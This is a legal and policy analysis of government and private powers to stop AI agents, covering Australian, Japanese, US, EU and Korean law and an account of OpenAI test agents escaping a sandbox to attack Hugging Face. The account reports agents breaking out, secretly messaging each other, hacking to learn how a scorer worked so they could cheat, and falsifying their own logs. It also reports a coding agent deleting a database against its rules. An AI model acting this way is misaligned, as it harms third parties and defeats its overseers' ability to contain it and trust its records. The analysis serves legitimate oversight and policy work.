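Australia created the data disruption warrant in 2021 for cases where police can disrupt a crime but a prosecution isn't feasible. It lets the Australian Federal Police (AFP) add, copy, delete or alter data on a computer. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission could originally apply for the warrants too, but it had made no applications by mid-2025. Parliament has since removed that power, and the section on the Commission's applications no longer appears in the *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* (current version on the Federal Register of Legislation, dated 27 August 2026).

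The text of the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) requires the officer to suspect three things on reasonable grounds:

- Somebody has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a "relevant offence", which generally means one with a maximum penalty of at least three years in prison.
- The offence involves data on the target computer.
- Disrupting that data is likely to "substantially assist" in frustrating the offence or others of the same kind.

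A senior AFP officer must endorse the application. A judge or a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which mainly reviews government decisions, then decides whether the suspicion is reasonable and the disruption is "reasonably necessary and proportionate". The judge or member must consider the alternatives and the likely effect on people using the computer lawfully. A warrant can last 90 days, compared with 14 days for the FBI's PlugX warrants, and police can ask to extend it. The AFP can also get an order requiring someone who knows the system to help, and refusing can be punished by up to 10 years in prison, according to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts* (2021).

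A senior officer can authorise the disruption if there is an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial damage to property and no time to apply. Within 48 hours, that officer must ask a judge or tribunal member to approve the decision.

Police may damage data only where this is reasonably necessary and proportionate. They must not cause anyone a permanent loss of money, digital currency or property other than data. Deleting an AI agent's files might destroy the only copy of the key to its cryptocurrency wallet. If the coins belonged to a fraud victim, the deletion would breach the warrant, so police would need to save the key first.

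The AFP has seldom used the power. It obtained two warrants in 2021–22, none the next year and one in 2023–24, according to the Parliament of Australia's digest of the 2026 bill that extended the scheme. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25* lists four more. The offences they targeted included dealing in personal financial information and hacking with intent to commit fraud. A tribunal member refused one application until the AFP supplied more information. Nobody used the emergency procedure in 2023–24 or 2024–25.

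The AFP must tell the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, within seven days of doing anything under a warrant. It must also report any material loss or damage to lawful users.

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews Australia's security laws, found the warrants effective but recommended that only judges, preferably retired ones, issue them, with independent technical advice. He also recommended that the warrants be available only when other measures would not work. The Australian Government (2025) "noted" these recommendations and left them for a wider reform of surveillance law. Parliament extended the power until September 2029 despite an objection from the Law Council of Australia.

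Independent technical advice, which Edgar also wants for American courts, would matter more with an AI agent than with known malware. A tribunal member would find it hard to judge a police prediction that deleting certain files will stop the agent.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan's legislature passed new cyber defence laws in May 2025. They let the government monitor certain communications for signs of an attack, and let police and the armed forces break into the computers used in an attack and neutralise them, for example by deleting harmful programs. More than 99% of the attack traffic that Japan's police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's official explanation of the laws, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025).

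The police power is in a new Article 6-2 of the law on police officers' duties. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bill, a designated officer can act on two conditions:

1. The officer has found traffic that serves, or is suspected of serving, an attack on cybersecurity or another wrongful act involving information technology.
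2. There is an urgent need to act, because leaving the traffic alone could lead to serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property.

The officer can order the administrator of the computer sending the traffic to take the steps normally needed to prevent the harm, or take them directly. The steps must work over a network and concern the computer's operation. That seems to cover stopping a program remotely, but not physically removing the server.

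Japanese officers ordinarily need prior approval from a new independent commission, but if there is no time to get it, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. Japan Press Weekly, a publication close to the Japanese Communist Party, has criticised the lack of a requirement for a court warrant. The commission also reviews the monitoring of communications. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reported concerns that monitoring in peacetime could violate the constitution's guarantee of confidential communications.

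Japan's police will deal with most attacks and its armed forces with more complex, organised ones, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense*. The Japanese National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025) sets guidelines for both. It describes the typical target as a campaign in which a particular attacker repeatedly goes after the government or critical infrastructure. The council, a group of senior ministers, discusses the plan for responding.

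The government set 1 October 2026 as the starting date. Trend Micro's *「能動的サイバー防御」で組織は何に備えるべきか* (2026) reported that the commission was already in place by August. By December the power to neutralise computers was only two months old, so there was little evidence of how strictly the commission would apply the conditions.

### Is a dangerous machine enough?

None of the three powers was written with ownerless AI agents in mind, so what follows is analysis.

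The German operation offers the least help. The authorities justified their actions against Emotet as part of a criminal case against its human operators. If the bookkeeping agent from the earlier examples broke into computers without anyone intending it, German investigators could open a case while they looked for a culprit, but once they concluded that there wasn't one, they would face much the same difficulty as the FBI.

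Australia's warrant is more flexible. The target can be "a particular computer", or one used by a person "whose identity may or may not be known", so police don't have to identify the operator. Unlike the American botnet rule, the warrant also doesn't require the computer to have been damaged. A server that an agent rented with a stolen credit card could therefore qualify if police suspected a human fraudster.

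But the warrant still depends on an offence, and software can't commit one. Police might get around this by pointing to a crime that people are likely to commit later. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has been collecting strangers' bank details on a server that criminals can reach. Police could seek a warrant to delete the details before anyone sells them. They could perhaps delete the agent too, arguing that it would otherwise collect more. This argument would not work for an agent that disrupts a hospital's computers and leaves nothing for a criminal to exploit.

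Japan's law comes closest to letting an officer act solely because a machine is dangerous. The officer has to suspect wrongful traffic and fear serious harm, but does not have to identify an offender or establish what anyone intended. A defender of the agent's host could argue that only a person can commit a "wrongful act". That argument would probably fail in an emergency, since traffic from a runaway agent may look just like traffic from a human hacker. The danger to the hospital would also be the same even if investigators later learned that no human had intended the attack.

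Of the three, Japan's power is the most likely to reach an agent with no identified operator, provided the agent is attacking something and the likely harm is serious. Neither Japan's power nor Australia's warrant would reach an agent that rents a server, earns its money honestly and leaves other people's computers alone.

### When the server is abroad

The Emotet file worked in any country where an infected computer accepted it, but its legality outside Germany was much less clear. German criminal procedure can authorise German officers, but it can't give them another country's permission to act on computers there. A government that objected could treat the removal of Emotet as unauthorised interference with a computer on its territory.

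Japan has accepted this risk openly. In its guidelines, the National Security Council expects officers to act against computers abroad, because most attacks come from there. The police must consult the foreign minister beforehand, but Japanese law does not require the other country's consent. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* warns of possible international repercussions. These could be awkward if the server belonged to an ordinary cloud company in a friendly country and the agent was only one of its customers. Asking that company to close the account would be safer, although a Japanese order would not normally bind an administrator abroad.

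Australia is stricter. If it becomes apparent that the data is in a foreign country, the warrant covers it only if an appropriate official of that country has agreed. If an agent moved from a server in Sydney to one in Singapore while a warrant was in force, the AFP would need Singapore's agreement to continue once the officer in charge learned where it had gone.

The Act makes an exception when the location of the data "is unknown or cannot reasonably be determined" and the officers carrying out the warrant are in Australia. An agent that hides its location or keeps moving could therefore be easier to disable lawfully than one that stays on a known server abroad. The exception would be of limited use, because police would still need a way to reach the agent without knowing where it was.

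## An AI agent attack stopped by its victim: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, forced hundreds of AI agents out of its systems without knowing who had launched them or where they were running. OpenAI realised about a week later that the agents were its own. Neither company needed a warrant or court order, because each acted on systems it controlled.

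### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. The research model carried out most of the intrusion. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent is told to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. The agents could still use an internal service for installing software, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in it.

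OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

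The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The agents under test had also worked out how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. A court that used such records to decide what an agent had done would have to take this into account.

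OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the main dates:

- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet.
- **11–13 July:** Using login credentials that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines.
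- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion.
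- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after they first ran code at Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to pass messages and explore the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

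### Who stopped what

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It still did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It could not use the leading commercial models to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Instead, it ran a freely available Chinese model on its own computers.

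Hugging Face could lawfully delete an intruder's program from its own systems, whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or software that nobody was directing. The CFAA forbids access and damage without authorisation, and Hugging Face decides who is authorised to use its systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also authorised companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, or on another organisation's with its written consent. That Act was temporary, but a company does not need it to remove a program from its own server.

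This ended the intrusion but did not disable the agents. They were running on OpenAI's computers, which Hugging Face could not reach. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents in OpenAI's tests were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier attack.

It is also hard to tell how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with detecting and stopping the activity. But Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they could not establish why so many ended at once. An ownerless agent might not be part of a test run that ends.

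OpenAI could do much more, since it owned the model and ran the agents. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI had every legal right to act and full access to its own systems, but it still needed nine days to find everything it wanted to stop. No official ordered it to take these steps, although the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* would allow such an order.

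The agents launched the attack from an application that a customer of a third company, the cloud provider Modal, had put online. The application ran any code sent to it without requiring a password. Modal said that the agents had stayed within the customer's own container, a sealed-off software environment, and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Nothing suggests that the customer knew the agents were using its application. Anyone who acted against the application as if it belonged to the attacker would have been interfering with an innocent party's property, much as in a botnet case.

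### Did OpenAI commit a crime?

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA. Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that the graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that disrupted thousands of computers. Morris called it an experiment and said he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers without authorisation, and the law at the time did not require him to intend the harm that followed.

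The main difference between the cases is that Morris deliberately sent his program to strangers' machines, while OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only inside a test, and tried to keep them there.

Other AI companies had similar incidents. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations during testing, that a Meta model had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" let it onto the internet, and that Google had made a similar disclosure (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The agency interviewed four lawyers for the report.

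They disagreed about how legally exposed the companies are. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the break-ins. Even if an agent intends something, he said, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared such a company to a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. Sid Mody, another former prosecutor, thought the law could develop in several directions.

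Nelson's comparison to an unlocked cage suits a negligence lawsuit better than a hacking prosecution. Even the CFAA offence that covers reckless damage requires intentional unauthorized access, so failing to contain an agent is not enough.

Prosecutors could try to close the gap with wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The law firm Alston & Bird discusses this in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). It says a conviction would probably be difficult when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, but that the analysis could change if the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

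OpenAI had disabled some safeguards, and it had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet when it should not have. But much of the earlier trouble took place on OpenAI's own computers, where the agents could do damage without breaking into anyone else's. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI investigated, made repairs and told the software's maker about the flaw, so it is hard to argue that the company was avoiding the facts. On the published evidence, a negligence claim looks much stronger than a criminal charge.

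The dispute also affects who can stop an agent. If nobody at OpenAI committed a CFAA offence, the FBI would have had trouble using a botnet warrant against the agents once it knew where they came from.

### An order aimed at people who use AI to hack

The president signed Executive Order 14409 in early June 2026. As Perez explains, section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It points prosecutors to existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The order does not give any official the power to halt an AI system.

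The wording fits a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank, but it fits OpenAI badly because OpenAI was using its agents to take a test. An executive order also can't remove a statute's intent requirement, and Alston & Bird notes that this one creates no new claims and does not expand the CFAA.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, took a similar position before Congress in September. According to Tucker, he suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of any of the companies by 24 September.

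*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents.

### Suing the developer

One such lawsuit began on 29 September, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

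The California law bars one defence, but the nonprofit must still prove its allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so. The need to prove knowledge may be why the complaint emphasises the earlier warnings. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok". OpenAI can also point out that the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is not Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

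Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity may be more useful to future victims. Perplexity's AI browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but it was on hold during an appeal when the law firm Alston & Bird wrote about it in July. The firm notes that the judge focused on Amazon's withdrawal of permission, not on whether a human had directed each visit.

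If other courts follow this approach, a victim could strengthen its case by telling the developer to keep its agents out, because a developer that then let them return could hardly claim ignorance. But the victim has to know which developer to tell, and Hugging Face did not know until 20 July.

### The FTC chairman's objection to the word "rogue"

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. He rejects the idea that an agent acted and the company did not. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and promised to keep objecting for as long as he is chairman. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what people had told it to do.

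The Hugging Face records only partly support him. OpenAI told its agents to hack and had trained the research model to be persistent. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they recognised that this was out of scope.

Ferguson's argument is stronger if the question is who gave an agent the power to do harm. Brinsa describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small software company, where a coding agent broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. It could do so because people had created an access token that allowed the deletion and had left it where the agent found it.

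The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant to break into a computer. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. By early October the FTC was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

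Ferguson's remarks are not a rule or a court decision, and he has not always favoured holding developers responsible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company should not be liable merely because other people could misuse its product. The two positions are consistent if liability depends on the company's own knowledge and control, but it is still arguable whether a developer would be liable when its customer lost control of an agent.

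His approach would also do little about an ownerless agent. If an agent is only a tool, the FTC has to find the person or company that used or supplied it before issuing an order.

### If nobody had found the source

Suppose OpenAI had never connected its tests with the attack, and the agent's origin had remained unknown. No court has considered what a victim may do to such an agent, so the following is analysis rather than settled law.

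Hugging Face could still have blocked traffic, because a company may refuse connections to its own network without first identifying the sender. It could also have deleted the public datasets on its platform that carried some of the agents' commands. The main legal risk would come from blocking too much. The agents used ordinary web services, and blocking every address belonging to a cloud provider could shut out paying customers. Those customers might complain that Hugging Face had broken its contracts, but the blocking would not be a computer crime.

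Reporting the launchpad to Modal would also have been lawful. Modal or its customer could then have taken the application offline. The agents would have lost their base, but they could have looked for another one. The report might still have helped to identify them. Hugging Face had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation. With that clue and the host's records, a John Doe lawsuit might have led to OpenAI.

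Entering the launchpad would have been much riskier. It belonged to Modal's customer, and the CFAA has no exception for a victim who breaks into a computer to stop an attack. Members of Congress proposed a limited defence for such victims in 2017 and 2019, but it did not become law. Written consent from the customer would have solved most of the problem. Without it, Hugging Face could perhaps have argued that everyone is authorised to use an application that runs anybody's code. That argument might justify sending the application some code, but it would be a weaker justification for taking files or deleting another user's program.

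Something like this may have happened. In the summary of its timeline, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad during a "counter-intervention". It does not explain there how it got them. There is no legal problem if Modal or the customer handed them over, but if Hugging Face accessed the launchpad and took them itself, the legality would depend on what the customer had allowed.

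The police could have gone further with a warrant. On 16 July Hugging Face thought that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a freely available one without any. A judge could reasonably have concluded from that description that a human criminal was responsible. A single launchpad would not have met the five-district condition for a botnet warrant, but an ordinary warrant could have covered it if officers knew which data centre it was in. By 21 July, after OpenAI's announcement, it would have been much harder to tell a judge that a human had intended the attack.

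Even that warrant would have covered only the launchpad and the evidence on it. The agents would still have been running at OpenAI, and officers would have needed to trace them there before anyone could shut them down.

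## Orders to the developer: the June 2026 export directive and the AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI voluntarily shut down its own agents in July 2026. Anthropic had less choice a month earlier, when the US government used export controls to restrict two of its models.

### An export control that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department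 had sent it.

Anthropic complied with the directive by withdrawing the models from all users, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws and that nobody had shown any harm. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop practically all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government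 should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't weigh Anthropic's result against the government's case.

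To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to powerful new models for testing.

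This kind of order is an unreliable way to stop a rogue agent. The directive took the models offline only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. A company with such controls could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans, along with any rogue agent on an American customer's account.

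### What Homeland Security could order

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, would create a power meant for AI. The bill before the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies covered by the bill would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a model to produce output
- end users' access
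- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order the company to take "proportionate" action, including any of those four steps. The order would not require a judge's prior approval or proof that a person had committed a crime. The bill would therefore avoid the intent problem that makes botnet warrants so hard to use against an agent acting on its own.

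The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how the system ran), notify operators and users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check that it had, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse and lets investigators examine the model afterwards.

A company that disagreed with the order could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that relied on the model could not use them.

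Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to hold a hearing and consider whether the company had acted in good faith.

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. At the start of December, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

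### Who and what the definitions cover

"Covered technology" means an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is one that operates such technology, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

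The revenue condition may leave out the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, Anthropic could not have been a covered entity for Fable before 2027. A court might instead count revenue from a company's models as a group, and the Secretary could change the definition in the annual update.

A covered incident is any of the following:

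1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

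The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the definition has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover a customer service agent that ends difficult chats early to improve its ratings. The Secretary would probably not shut down a major model over such behaviour, but the main legal safeguard against that would be the word "proportionate".

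These definitions, rather than the word "rogue" used in the sponsors' speeches, would determine when the Act applies. Once the Secretary classified an event as a covered incident, a model could be taken offline before any court reviewed the classification. The same behaviour would not expose a model to shutdown under these definitions if its developer had earned $499 million from the model.

### An agent that escapes from a test

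The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, companies would have to report an incident whenever a test provoked the bad behaviour it was designed to find.

But it could also exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) nonetheless presents that attack and the Anthropic episode as problems the bill addresses.

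Homeland Security could argue that the test legally ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that its agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Even if OpenAI lost that argument, it would probably not have been a covered entity for the research model that carried out most of the attack, because it had never offered that model to customers.

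The bill would not clearly have authorised the June directive either. People had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Fable had not escaped anyone's control, and Amazon's researchers were arguably conducting a structured test.

Congress could borrow a narrower exclusion from California's SB 53. That law requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". With similar wording in the federal bill, a company that set out to test hacking inside a sealed environment could not rely on the exclusion if its agents broke out and attacked somebody else.

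### An agent with no operator

The Secretary's order must go to "the covered entity at issue". Suppose the business that launched the bookkeeping agent from earlier examples has closed, and the agent has started breaking into computers. If the agent uses a large company's commercial model, that company can receive the order. Because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, the Secretary could order the company to suspend the agent's account. If the agent were still only keeping the books, its operator's disappearance alone would not create a covered incident.

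But if the agent ran its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an order would probably have no suitable recipient. The developer can't stop a copy on a server it doesn't control. The cloud company controls the server, but it probably doesn't "operate" the model in the bill's sense and is unlikely to have earned $500 million from it.

The bill also would not apply to strangers who chose to run copies of the agent at home. Officials might be able to find them, but none would meet the revenue condition, and those with no commercial purpose would also be exempt. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights. That might bring more developers of open-weight models under the rules, but those developers would still have no control over copies that other people have already downloaded.

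Lieu's public argument for urgency has been about models whose weights stay with the developer. In August he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, might make ownerless agents less common. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop standards for tracking agents and verifying who built and operates them (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The standards could help when a legitimate business loses track of an agent, but someone who wanted to hide an agent's origin would have little reason to follow them.

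### Does the government need a kill switch?

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) disputes that the government already has the tools it needs. He calls the June directive "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined thresholds for its use and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He is right about June, and Anthropic's complaint about the process supports him.

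Lieu also says that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down "only when nothing less will do". The bill requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. It includes graduated steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities, in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing the rules.

Bill Gates thinks the whole discussion is premature. Giella reports that he told NBC News AI systems could not yet seize computers for themselves and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July attack partly supports his view, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, and with better monitoring it would have known sooner. But monitoring would not establish who could intervene if a company saw the warning and decided to carry on.

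In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objected that lawmakers calling for kill switches had left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill names the Secretary as the official who would use them. Its answer on when a shutdown would be justified is weaker, because almost any unintended goal could count as loss of control.

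Lieu, one of the sponsors, answers the worry that the bill would hold back American companies by comparing a kill switch to a car's brakes, which make it safe to drive fast. That is a reasonable defence of requiring companies to have an off switch, but they may worry more about the government ordering them to use it. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for turning the system back on. He also notes that the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, even if serious harm was imminent.

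In September the Senate blocked a simpler proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build their systems so that humans could shut them down.

### Stop powers in Europe and Asia

Perez found binding stop requirements in seven AI instruments, but only three deal with stopping an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four (a newer Korean law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act) mostly concern stopping a service or somebody's use of it. The California law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

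The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build in a "stop" button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. The person overseeing the system can use the button, and organisations using the system must suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions for use may create a risk. But the Act gives no public authority the power to use the button.

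National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days if the system breaks the rules. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring the Commission could cost the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit products that a company is responsible for, and would do little about an agent with no owner.

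Korea's older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, has a more suitable trigger. The head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" if it is needed to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Anyone who develops or uses the technology, or provides a service with it, must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency doesn't have to wait for an incident or identify a crime, and the law sets no revenue threshold, so the agency could ask someone unconnected to the developer to switch off an open-weight copy running at home. If the agent had no owner, the agency would have to argue that the host counts as a user or provider.

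Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share it and no dedicated institution supports it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Perez thinks Vietnam has divided responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall.

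### More than one place to stop an agent

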